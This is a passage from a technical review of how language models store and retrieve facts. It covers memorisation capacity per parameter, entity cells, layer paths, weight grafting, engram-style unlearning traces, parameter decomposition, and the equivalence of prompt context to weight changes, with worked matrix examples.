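Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, applied this to invented biographies. A program picked each person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and pronoun at random, which gives 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. It then stated these facts in varied sentences. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters until each fact had appeared 1,000 times, and counted the remaining uncertainty only at the words that stated a fact. The best models stored about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. When each fact had appeared 100 times, they stored about 1 bit per parameter. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge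 in English Wikipedia and English textbooks together.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token therefore carried 11 bits of information, and each string 704. Because the strings had no patterns to learn, a model could predict them only by memorising them. As the dataset grew, the total amount a model memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, for models of up to about 20 million parameters.

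The two experiments differ in ways that could account for most of the gap. The models of biographies also had to learn how the sentences work and how to find an attribute from a name under many wordings. The weights that do this count towards the size of the model, but what they hold does not count as knowledge. Morris and colleagues counted everything there was to learn. They also trained for a million steps of 2,048 strings, which amounts to about 2,000 passes through a set of a million strings. (They describe the lower figure as an estimate from quantization, meaning storing the weights with fewer digits. Allen-Zhu and Li in fact derived it from the prediction errors of models trained at 16-bit precision, and used quantization as a further test.)

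Neither number holds for every model. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues on small transformers trained to memorise random labels, and found about 0.78 bits per parameter. Numerical precision affects capacity less than one might expect. When Morris and colleagues doubled precision from 16 to 32 bits per weight, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li cut precision to 8 bits after training with almost no loss of capacity, though at 4 bits it fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

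They also removed every MLP from some models. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, these models still stored about 2 bits per parameter, so attention weights can hold facts too. When each fact appeared only 100 times, their capacity was lower by a factor of more than 1.5. Models may simply learn facts fastest in their MLPs.

Larger models show a similar dependence on size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested 93 models with known parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, on up to 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity. Accuracy rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of size (R² = 0.91, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly at reasoning. The close fit is partly a result of how the questions were selected, because Li dropped those that a weaker reference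 model answered correctly and a stronger one did not. In mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, the total number of parameters predicted knowledge better (R² = 0.67) than the number in use at one time (0.41), as one would expect if facts persist in weights that are idle for most inputs.

### Cells, paths and question formats

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 looked for the facts themselves, with apparently conflicting results. The most local result comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, who searched seven models for *entity cells*, single hidden units in an MLP that respond to one person, place or work. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every hidden unit at the last token of the name. They compared each activation with the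 unit's usual level on 399 general prompts and ranked the units by

score = (average deviation)² / (spread across prompts)

which favours units that respond both strongly and consistently.

In Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, 99% of the top-ranked units were in the first six of 28 layers. To test a unit, the experimenters multiplied its activation by a negative number. When they multiplied the activation of Barack Obama's unit by −3, the score for recall of facts about him dropped from 1.0 to 0.12, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, 131 of the 200 units they tested had such a selective effect. They then replaced the name in a question with "X", gave X the average activations of all entities and switched on the named entity's unit. On 109 questions that the model could answer from the real name, the right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3% of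 the time, compared with 1.8% when they switched on another entity's unit. The same unit usually responded to misspellings of "Barack Obama", and a single unit responded to "Paris" in several scripts.

These cells more plausibly start the lookup of facts about Obama than store them all. Yona and colleagues interpret them as access points that identify an entity so that later layers can retrieve its properties. Some entities share a cell. In the published list, Madrid shares one with Atlético de Madrid, and Japan with the Empire of Japan. Multiplying by −3 reverses and triples a cell's usual output rather than just removing it, so it could also cancel contributions from elsewhere. The injection figure is somewhat inflated because the experimenters chose the best strength for each entity.

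The result is also weaker in other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, 40 of the 200 cells passed the suppression test, and only 5 of those 40 passed the injection test. The counts were the same in Mistral-7B. The result held up better in OLMo-7B, where 37 cells passed the suppression test and 23 of those passed the injection test.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process a name before a model can answer. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". First they found the earliest layer at which they could freeze the activations for the name and still get "German". This layer averaged between 4 and 5 in Llama and about 8 in Qwen. Then they skipped layers by substituting those layers' activations from the same prompt about Bill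 Gates, for whom the answer is "English". If the model still output "German", the skipped layer was unnecessary.

The remaining layers formed a minimal path, a set from which no layer could be removed. These paths had about 6 steps on average in Llama and 8 in Qwen, counting the initial word vectors, and they often skipped layers. When Hochman and colleagues let the search continue into deeper layers, it found a different path to the same answer for 80.1% of Llama's prompts and 82.7% of Qwen's. Sometimes the beginning of one path worked with the end of the other. The search was not exhaustive, so there may be more paths.

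However, a layer on a path may not contain any part of the fact. It may only put the name into a form that the next layer can use, or make readable an answer that an earlier layer has retrieved. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. These paths could be spare routes in normal operation or leftovers from training.

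Whether a language model recalls a fact can depend as much on how a question is worded as on its subject. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, compared tasks such as answering an open question, filling in a blank, choosing from a list and judging whether a statement is true. If these tasks all drew on one stored copy of "Paris is the capital of France", a model that learned the fact for one task should soon be able to use it in any other task it already knew how to do. Elhelo and colleagues followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B. In 47.9% of the 1,031 fact-and-task pairs that could test this prediction, the model failed to use the fact in the other task within the expected time.

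They then looked in four other models for the weights responsible. For each fact and task, an optimiser searched for a small set of hidden units and attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) whose removal would spoil the answer on that task but spare other tasks and other facts. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the chosen sets cut accuracy on the intended task by 29% to 89%, and accuracy on every other task and group of facts fell by at most 8%.

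This design cannot rule out a common store that each task reaches by a separate route, because an optimiser penalised for damaging other tasks will avoid any parts the tasks share. The checkpoint results are evidence against a simple version of that idea, but a route could also develop at different times for different facts. Another experiment suggests that the routes connect. When models could reason in writing before answering, removing a task's own set did much less harm than when they answered directly, and removing another task's set did more. For landmarks in Gemma-2-9B, removing the task's own set reduced accuracy by 20% to 72% for direct answers, but by only 12% to 30% for answers with reasoning.

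Apart from the study of checkpoints, these experiments all interfere with activations inside a finished model. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, swapped weights instead. They fine-tuned (further trained) four language models on about 10,000 texts about invented film casts. They then ran each original model but switched to its fine-tuned weights at chosen words or in chosen components. Replacing activations also overwrites whatever earlier layers had put there, so grafting has the advantage of leaving the incoming activations alone and changing only what the model does with them.

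Suppose the model has to complete a sentence that names an actor and stops just before a co-star's name. Using the fine-tuned weights at only the first actor's name and the last word before the answer recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance. Using them everywhere except those two places recovered almost nothing. For some models and sentences, one of the two places was enough. The fine-tuned weights could "enrich" the name with the new fact early on, or "recall" the fact at the last word, even if the original weights had processed the name. In Gemma and Llama, most of the recall effect came from the MLPs and attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers. The pattern also held, more weakly, for Gemma fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles about recent films.

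Nief and colleagues separated the fact from the general skill by using the *reversal curse*, in which a model that learns "A starred with B" often cannot complete "B starred with". An associative memory has the same limitation because its matrix W turns a key into a value, but multiplying W by the value does not generally give back the key.

### Which experiment would show what

The matrix [ 2.2, −0.4 ; 0.4, 2.2 ] from earlier shows how one memory can look local, distributed or redundant. Its two hidden units take the values 0.6 and 0.8 for the Space Needle, and 0.8 and −0.6 for the Eiffel Tower. All four weights serve both facts, so the memory looks distributed. With the second unit off, the memory places the Space Needle in Paris, by 2.4 to 1.8, but still gets the Eiffel Tower right, so an experimenter might call that unit a Space Needle cell. With only the first unit off, the second stays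 at its usual 0.8 for the Space Needle and the memory returns Seattle, by 3.2 to −2.4. The Eiffel Tower answer is also still correct, which looks like redundancy.

In a model with only two facts, a shared unit can easily look specialised. In a model that knows millions, changing a shared unit would normally disrupt many other facts, so a convincing test of an entity cell has to check many entities besides the target. It should also set the unit to its ordinary level instead of reversing it. If the model then does worse on only one entity, across all its properties and several question formats, access to that entity depends on the unit. Showing that the unit's weights store the facts would require a further test, such as copying those weights from a model that knows a new fact and checking whether the fact transfers.

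If a fact were distributed across layers, grafting the weights of any one layer would recover little, while grafting several together would recover the fact. Showing that a fact is stored redundantly requires removing one sufficient set of weights and finding that another still produces the answer without substituted activations. Elhelo and colleagues suggest repeating their search within one task, leaving out the parts already found. To test for separate stores, one could also reverse their objective and look for weights whose removal spoils a fact on every task while sparing other facts. Finding such weights would favour a shared store with several routes to it.

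These results concern different stages of recall, so they conflict less than their titles suggest. A model can identify Obama through very few units and still need several layers to retrieve his wife's name. Models also differ, and a single entity cell was rarely enough in some of them, including Llama 3.1 8B, where Hochman and colleagues found a second path for most facts.

Grafting is the most direct evidence that content is stored in the weights, since a model given the new weights at two positions can produce facts that it never learned. But a weight matrix holds a particular fact only in relation to the keys that reach it, which are activations computed by earlier layers. If further training changed those keys, the same matrix would return different answers, even though its own weights had not changed.

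## Splitting a network's weights into separate stored items

Deleting one landmark from the two-fact memory required knowing its key, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of keys. One approach is to collect examples of an item and calculate which part of the weights responds to them. Another is to split all the weights into simple parts and then find out what each part does. Both approaches can delete some things from small networks quite cleanly, but neither has produced a split that the weights alone determine.

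### A trace calculated from examples

Neuroscientists call the lasting physical trace of an experience an *engram*, and look for it in animals by silencing or reactivating particular cells. *AI Engram* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) turns four criteria from that research into conditions on a weight matrix. Suppose the item is the class "cat" in a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The trace should do nothing when the photograph shows something else (specificity). It should reproduce the internal state that the trained network reaches on cats, not only the right label (reactivation). Adding it to the untrained network should produce that state (sufficiency), and subtracting it from the trained network should remove that state (necessity).

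For one layer, let W₀ be the weights before learning, W₁ the weights after it, and ΔW the difference. The columns of X⁺ are the activations that enter the layer on the target inputs, here cats, and the columns of X⁻ are those on the reference inputs, here everything else. The trace W⁺ should make (W₀ + W⁺)X⁺ close to W₁X⁺, and (W₁ − W⁺)X⁺ close to W₀X⁺, while W⁺X⁻ stays close to zero. Adding up the squared errors gives

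L(W⁺) = 2‖(W⁺ − ΔW)X⁺‖² + 2‖W⁺X⁻‖²

A single term covers both sufficiency and necessity, because adding the trace and subtracting it impose the same condition on a single linear layer. The two can differ only in a whole network, which has nonlinear steps, so they need separate experiments there.

L is smallest where its slope is zero. Writing Σ⁺ for X⁺X⁺ᵀ and Σ⁻ for X⁻X⁻ᵀ, this happens when W⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻) = ΔWΣ⁺. Kwon and colleagues then treat the starting weights as zero, so that ΔW is simply the finished matrix W:

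W⁺ = WΣ⁺(Σ⁺ + Σ⁻)†

The dagger marks the pseudoinverse, which is the ordinary inverse whenever one exists. Each Σ is the sum of each input's outer product with itself, so it shows which directions the inputs occupy and how strongly. Everything to the right of W is a filter that roughly keeps each direction in proportion to the target's share of the activity there. The calculation takes one pass through the examples and no gradient descent.

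The memory W = [ 1, 2 ; 2, −1 ] can serve as a test, with the Space Needle's key (1, 0) as the target. If the only reference input is the Eiffel Tower's key (0, 1), then Σ⁺ + Σ⁻ is the identity matrix and the filter is [ 1, 0 ; 0, 0 ]. The trace is then exactly v₁k₁ᵀ, the term that stores the Space Needle.

Now let the only reference input be (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with the target. The sum of the two Σ matrices is [ 1.36, 0.48 ; 0.48, 0.64 ] and the filter becomes [ 1, −0.75 ; 0, 0 ]. Subtracting the trace still reduces the output for the Space Needle to zero, and it leaves the output for the reference input unchanged because 0.6 − 0.75 · 0.8 = 0. The row (1, −0.75) is also the direction that ROME's edit used for these keys. Overlap doesn't affect either result as long as the target is not a weighted sum of the reference inputs.

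With both (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8) as references, it is such a sum, and the formula has to compromise:

| Reference inputs | Trace W⁺ | Space Needle output left after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | [ 1, 0 ; 2, 0 ] | none |
| (0.6, 0.8) | [ 1, −0.75 ; 2, −1.5 ] | none |
| both | [ 0.82, −0.24 ; 1.64, −0.48 ] | 18% |

In the last case, the subtraction also shifts the Eiffel Tower's output from (2, −1) to (2.24, −0.52), which is still Paris, by a score of 5 to 1.2. All three rows use the same matrix and target, so the three traces differ only because the reference inputs do.

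### Removing classes and invented authors

Kwon and colleagues tested the method on ResNet-18, an image classifier, using CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. They scored each method by how closely its accuracies matched those of the ideal, a network retrained from scratch without the unwanted class, with 1 for a perfect match. Subtracting the trace at full strength, as the formula prescribes, scored 0.930, while further training on the other nine classes scored 0.952. Subtracting 0.6 of the trace scored 0.984, the best of the methods compared, but they chose 0.6 through a search on this same score and tuned the rival methods' settings in the same way. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, with the larger ResNet-50, full strength scored 0.988 and the best rival 0.980.

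The 0.6 subtraction best imitated a network that had never learned the class, but it left more of the class in the activations than such a network has. On a measure of how separable the forgotten class remained from the others inside the CIFAR-10 network, the 0.6 subtraction scored 0.611, the retrained network 0.410, and the full-strength subtraction 0.379.

Removing a class mainly reduced accuracy on related classes, as the two-dimensional example would suggest. CIFAR-100 arranges its classes in groups of five, such as kinds of tree. Removing one class from a ResNet-18 lowered accuracy on the others in its group by 0.80 percentage points on average and had almost no effect outside the group. Accuracy fell more on classes whose inputs were more like those of the removed class.

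The language experiment used a Llama-3.2-1B model fine-tuned on questions and answers about invented authors, and removed a tenth of that material. The strength of the subtraction varied from matrix to matrix according to the trace's relative size. On a scale where 1 is the fine-tuned model's word-for-word recall and 0 is that of a model that never saw the material, recall fell to 0.028, compared with 0.095 for the best gradient-based method. But the engram method did worse on tests of whether an outsider could detect that the model had once trained on the material, scoring 0.645 out of 1 against 0.955 for the best rival. It took about two minutes, while gradient-based methods took tens of minutes to an hour.

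Subtracting the trace only from the query and key matrices in attention and the "gate" matrices in the MLPs gave an overall score of 0.819, the same as subtracting it everywhere. Subtracting it everywhere except those matrices gave 0.238. These matrices mostly control where attention goes and which hidden units are active, so the subtraction may block access to the facts without erasing them.

This evidence concerns necessity and specificity. One demonstration addresses sufficiency. In a network that reconstructs photographs of faces, adding the trace for "glasses" or "goatee" strengthened that attribute. Strengthening an attribute the network already has is easier than giving it to a network that lacks it.

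### What the estimator takes for granted

Networks start from random weights or, in fine-tuning, from pretrained ones, rather than from zero. The weights before fine-tuning were available in the Llama experiment, so Kwon and colleagues could put the true change into the formula in place of the finished weights. The overall score fell from 0.818 to 0.446, and word-for-word recall rose from 0.028 to 0.617. They explain that changing one layer alters the activations that reach the next, so the layers would have to be solved in sequence. Aiming for an output of zero avoids this problem because zero is the right target at every layer, whatever the input.

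This makes the method fast, but it also means that the trace covers the finished network's whole response to the target inputs, including whatever pretraining contributed, rather than only what the network gained by learning about those authors. Kwon and colleagues accept this and describe the result as a functional component of the final network rather than a reconstruction of what each item added. This is looser than the usual definition of an engram, which is a trace left by a particular experience.

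The formula also returns a trace for any division of the data, even an arbitrary one. If the photographs were split at random into two equal piles, Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ would be nearly equal, the filter would be close to half the identity matrix, and the "trace" of each pile would be about half of W. The two traces would still add up to W on the inputs in use, so a correct sum is not evidence that the network stores the items separately. Only the deletion tests can provide that evidence.

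The filter contains only activations, with no weights from the layer under study. A trace therefore depends on the keys that reach its layer, as a stored fact does, and further training that changed those keys would make the trace outdated.

### Splitting all the weights at once

*Parameter decomposition* tries to split a network's weights into components without starting from a list of items. The components must add up to the original weights, each should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, made every component as large as the whole network. It used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, kept a fixed number of them and trained those to reproduce the network's output. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) point out in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*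 that this version needs a lot of memory, requires someone to guess in advance how many components an input uses, and relies on gradients, which are often a poor guide to what matters.

Their own version builds each matrix from outer products, called subcomponents:

W ≈ U₁V₁ᵀ + U₂V₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the activations along one direction, V, and writes along another, U. It is causally important for an input to the extent that removing it would change the output. A helper network predicts this importance as a number g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, which leaves it intact if g = 1 and can remove some or all of it if g = 0. The method requires the output to stay the same under this scaling, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

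A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, and this penalty can select among them. For example, the memory W = [ 2.2, −0.4 ; 0.4, 2.2 ] had the keys (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If we split it into v₁k₁ᵀ and v₂k₂ᵀ, each landmark needs only one component, because the other gives zero, whereas if we split it into its two columns, each landmark needs both. The penalty therefore favours the split by landmark, even though no one supplied the keys. If the same matrix received only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), each input would need just one column, and the penalty would favour the split by columns.

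Requiring that unimportant components be removable in *any* combination rules out a kind of cheating. One could invent a separate component for every training text, each reproducing the right output for that text and marked unimportant for all others, plus one more so that the components add up to the original weights. This would pass a test that always removed all the unimportant components together, but it fails when the test leaves some of them in, because they interfere with the output.

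Random removals can miss the combinations that do the most damage, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds an adversary, a gradient search that looks for them. It also penalises subcomponents that are used on many inputs, to discourage one subcomponent from doing two unrelated jobs. The resulting method, adversarial parameter decomposition, is the first version to decompose a complete language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters.

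The method had 38,912 subcomponents available for 24 weight matrices, excluding those that convert tokens to vectors and back. It used 9,972 of them, and on average only 205 for any one token. When the decomposition was repeated with between half and four times as many available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a slightly different count, so it did not just reflect how many were available. Many subcomponents had recognisable functions. One in an attention layer responds to forms of "to be", and another to the word "it". When the model predicted a closing angle bracket in a piece of mathematics, removing two subcomponents cut its probability from 0.547 to 0.046.

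### How well the parts stand in for the whole

If the importance values are right, the important subcomponents should do the model's work on their own. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the prediction error with different parts left in, and compared it with how far through its original training the model had first reached the same error:

| Parts left in | Prediction error | Share of original training |
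|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Unimportant ones reduced by random amounts | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Removing the supposedly unimportant subcomponents erases much of what a model gains late in training. The errors still look close together because late training improves a model only slowly.

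The adversary did far more harm. The KL divergence between two sets of predictions is 0 when they match and grows as they differ. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, it was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40.2. Some combinations of subcomponents that the method labels unimportant are therefore essential to sensible output. Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but have not settled how much is enough. They do not want complete robustness, because a strong enough adversary can combine many tiny interferences that never matter in practice.

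Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand. It responds to the start of an emoticon, and they changed what it writes so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. The edit worked, with some side effects. Conventional fine-tuning of the same matrix on 947 examples did better on every measure. Fine-tuning on only 10 examples did better than the edit on text near the emoticons but disturbed other text more. The edit needed no training of its own, but Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked a favourable case.

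### Decomposing only what one input needs

Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, reduce the computation needed by decomposing only the parts of the weights that the model uses on chosen inputs. The rest of each matrix stays in a single large remainder. During training, the decomposed weights must reproduce the model's output on the chosen inputs without relying on the remainder, and on general text with the remainder switched on.

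For CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, this found 1,638 subcomponents using about 7% of the computation needed to decompose the same four-layer model in full. A model made of only these subcomponents gave predictions fairly close to the original's on CSS (a KL divergence of about 0.6) but far from them on other languages (2 or more). Many of the 1,638 also have uses outside CSS, so deleting them all would affect more than CSS. Deleting a few that respond almost only to CSS made predictions on CSS worse and barely changed those on other languages.

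The most convincing test used two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey found subcomponents specific to each line. Deleting them removed the endings "np" and "pd" but barely affected other text. They then swapped the write directions within each of two pairs of subcomponents. The model now completed numpy with "pd" and pandas with "np", including inside ordinary programs. The decomposition's training did not reward exchangeable parts, so the swap is better evidence than the deletion that the subcomponents carry the association. The test is an easy case, though, because both phrases are short and fixed.

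As with the engram method, the comparison inputs mattered. Decomposing the model on the two lines alone, without the general text, still produced subcomponents that reproduced those lines, but deleting these subcomponents did widespread damage.

Redundant storage causes more trouble because the method rewards using few subcomponents, so it can omit a second mechanism that does the same job. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy model to copy a number by two separate routes, and the decomposition missed many of the subcomponents involved. The CSS decomposition showed preliminary signs of the same fault. Deleting a fact by this method could therefore leave a working copy in the remainder.

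### Whether there is one right split

If a network has separate parts, repeated searches should find the same ones. Across full decompositions of the four-layer model from different random starts, the best-matching subcomponents had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 for the directions they write and 0.51 for those they read, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular directions. These scores are far above chance but well below what identical parts would give. Targeted decompositions of the two Python lines agreed more closely, especially on the directions subcomponents read. Of 77 subcomponents found for both lines together, 69 had a strong match in decompositions of one line or the other.

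Yet the same two lines use 1,708 subcomponents in the full decomposition. The targeted method can merge two subcomponents that always act together on the chosen inputs, because those inputs provide no way to distinguish them. The number of parts found for "import numpy as np" therefore depends on which other inputs the decomposition must explain.

Some of the disagreement between runs is harmless. For example, a mechanism that copies a two-dimensional signal unchanged is an identity matrix, and any two perpendicular directions split that matrix equally well, so different runs may return different pieces of the same real mechanism. But Bushnaq and colleagues leave open whether a network larger than a toy model has a single true set of mechanisms.

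*The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights* (2026) sets a stricter standard than repeatability. The same function should use largely the same weights in different contexts, damage to those weights should mainly impair that function, and later training on unrelated things should not change them. The deletions and the numpy exchange partly meet the second condition. Testing the third requires following a part through further training, but all of these decompositions describe a finished network.

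Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, argue that weights alone do not determine a decomposition, so activations should constrain it explicitly. Their method learns a set of features from the activations and assigns each feature one weight component, which is active only when the feature is present. They compared it with adversarial decomposition on one matrix from each of three larger models. A language model judge had to pick the odd one out of five examples, four of which used the same component. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For Qwen-3-8B, the judge succeeded 57% of the time with their components and 22% with the adversarial ones. For Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 62% and 20%.

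These components are easier to interpret partly because Cao and colleagues set fewer requirements for them. The components must reproduce the matrix's output on typical text, but they need not add up to the matrix, and the output need not stay the same under every combination of removals. On an input unlike any in that text, the sum of the components could produce a different output from the original weights.

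## Information held in activations, and its equivalence to a change of weights

If a user writes that the invented Zorvan Tower is in Lima, the model can then answer a question about the tower using only the text and the activations computed from it. Because the fact appears only in the prompt, dividing the model's weights into parts cannot reveal it. Yet for any one token of the answer, some change of weights would have had exactly the same effect without the prompt, so a correct answer cannot show whether the fact was stored in weights or activations.

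### Keys, values and recurrent state

Attention passes information from a prompt to later tokens through the keys and values it computed for the prompt's tokens. These keys and values are activations, and the program saves them in a *key-value cache* to avoid recomputing them. In Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, each of the 28 layers saves 1,024 numbers for a token's key and 1,024 for its value, for a total of 57,344 numbers per token.

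Removing a sentence's information from the cache is difficult because later entries may also contain it. Suppose the sentence after the one about Lima begins with "It". By the second layer, attention may have carried information about the tower and its city to that word, so the word's key and value reflect both. Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, point out that blocking attention to a deleted sentence would leave this information in place. Removing it completely requires recomputing every entry after the deleted text.

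The cache lasts as long as the program keeps it. If the cache is lost but the text survives, the model can rebuild it by processing the text again. The information is lost when the text is gone too, for example when a conversation outgrows the context window (the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once) and the program drops the oldest messages. Further training changes the queries that later tokens use to read a saved cache, so the new model generally has to process the text from the start.

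Other architectures compress the text into a state of fixed size. A traditional recurrent network computes a new state from the old one and the latest token, so later text can gradually overwrite earlier text. *Linear attention* leaves out the softmax, and what a query q reads from the context is then

(k₁·q) v₁ + (k₂·q) v₂ + … = (v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …) q

The sum in brackets is a single matrix that can replace the whole cache. It is also a linear associative memory, but its contents come from the prompt instead of from training. Facts with overlapping keys interfere with each other in it too. Like the cache, it lasts only until the program discards it.

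### Deriving the equivalent change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that a context has the same effect on a transformer block as a small change to its MLP. At a given token, which they call the query, attention outputs a without the context and a_C with it. If we ignore the residual connection for now, this output is the MLP's only input. The MLP's hidden units then receive W·a without the context and W·a_C with it, where W is the MLP's first weight matrix.

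The aim is to find a change ΔW that makes the hidden units receive W·a_C when attention supplies only a:

(W + ΔW) a = W a_C

Writing δ for the difference a_C − a, this becomes ΔW a = W δ. One solution is

ΔW = (W δ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

because multiplying it by a gives W δ times aᵀa / ‖a‖², which is 1. The hidden units now receive the same numbers as before, so everything after them is the same too. The only condition is that a is not zero.

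The change is a single outer product, so it has rank one, like the edits that ROME makes to facts. It is also the smallest change that works, measured by the sum of its squared entries. Any other solution is ΔW + N, where N is a nonzero matrix with Na = 0. The sum for ΔW + N equals the sum for ΔW plus the sum for N, so it is larger.

For example, let W = [ 2, 1 ; 0, 1 ] and suppose that the context moves the attention output from a = (1, 2) to a_C = (2, 1). Then δ is (1, −1), W δ is also (1, −1), and ‖a‖² is 5. The change and the new matrix are

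ΔW = [ 0.2, 0.4 ; −0.2, −0.4 ]  and  W + ΔW = [ 2.2, 1.4 ; −0.2, 0.6 ]

Multiplying the new matrix by (1, 2) gives (5, 1), and so does multiplying the old one by (2, 1).

A second token in the same context has an attention output that moves from (2, −1) to (3, −1), so its hidden units should receive (5, −1). The first token's ΔW has no effect here because (2, −1) is perpendicular to (1, 2), and the patched matrix still maps (2, −1) to (3, −1). The second token requires a different ΔW, [ 0.8, −0.4 ; 0, 0 ].

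Adding the two changes gives the matrix [ 3, 1 ; −0.2, 0.6 ], which produces the correct output for both tokens. But two linearly independent inputs and their outputs determine a 2 × 2 matrix, so this matrix maps a third token with a = (3, 1), the sum of the first two, to (10, 0) regardless of the context's actual effect on that token. With softmax attention, the effect of a context is not generally a fixed matrix applied to a, so no single ΔW will be exact for every query.

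### From one block to a whole model

In a real transformer, the attention output also bypasses the MLP through the residual stream. Correcting the MLP's input is then not enough, because the block's output still lacks δ. Dherin and colleagues added δ to the offset, or bias, at the end of the MLP. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every token position, to blocks after the first and to layer normalisation, which rescales activations.

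Many current models, including Llama and Gemma, have no such offset. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, showed that changing other weights can have the same effect. In a Llama-style block, if y is the vector that enters the MLP's last matrix, adding δyᵀ / ‖y‖² to that matrix adds exactly δ to the output. In Gemma, a vector of trainable scaling factors can absorb the difference. The proof does not cover blocks that normalise the MLP's output without a trainable scale, because the output's length is then limited and the weights cannot absorb a large enough δ.

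To patch a whole model, Goldwaser and colleagues run it with the context and record each layer's output. They then run it without the context and correct one layer at a time until each output matches the record. They tried this on Gemma 3 1B with a prompt requesting a one-sentence Mars weather forecast from an annoyed robot. They recalculated the patches for every new token to absorb the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. At 32-bit precision, the patched model chose the same token as the original every time. At 16-bit precision, it did so for 87.5% of tokens, and a numerically more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%. The method also worked with an image in the prompt and on Falcon-7B, a model with a different design.

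Some researchers go further and describe the process as learning. If the context arrives one token at a time, the equivalent ΔW changes at each step, and Dherin and colleagues show that these steps have the form of gradient descent. They concede that the form alone is weak evidence, since any series of additions to a matrix can be written that way. Better evidence comes from a special case with linear attention and hand-picked weights, where a prompt of worked examples has exactly the effect of one gradient step on the squared error. In small transformers trained to fit straight-line relationships, the equivalent weight changes also pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples. These results don't establish whether the same holds for a language model that has just been told about a tower.

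### One patch for many questions

An exact patch saves no work, because calculating it requires running the model with the context first. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, therefore looked for one fixed change that is approximately right for many tokens. For n example tokens, the change with the smallest total squared error is

ΔW = (W δ₁a₁ᵀ + … + W δₙaₙᵀ) (a₁a₁ᵀ + … + aₙaₙᵀ)⁻¹

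The second bracket corrects for overlap between the examples. For the two perpendicular tokens above, the formula gives the sum of their separate changes.

Mazzawi and colleagues applied this layer by layer to Gemma 3 1B and compared the patched model with the original model and its full prompt:

| What the prompt contained | Accuracy with the prompt | Accuracy with the fixed patch |
|---|---|---|
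| Instruction to add numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to translate French words | 97.4% | 92.7% |
| Invented dictionary with 4 entries | 100% | 100% |
| Invented dictionary with 32 entries | 100% | 91% |
| Instruction to name a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |

Accuracy on the invented dictionaries dropped considerably when the test questions followed different templates from those used to calculate the patch. The patch had partly tied the new entries to particular wordings.

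The capitals result shows a different use of context. The prompt determined which facts the model retrieved from its weights, but did not contain the answers. Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026) studied this in a one-layer transformer in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein → Germany, Isaac Newton → England, Marie Curie → ?" gives the relation only by example, and the model must find the answer in its weights. They built an MLP that stored the facts, froze it, and trained only the part of attention that depends on word position. Eight training sequences were often enough for high accuracy. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) also reports that fine-tuning on prompts about some subjects improved recall for subjects left out of the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning can therefore change the weights by teaching the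 model a new way to retrieve facts it already stores, without adding new ones. A fact in the weights may be of little use until the context selects it.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

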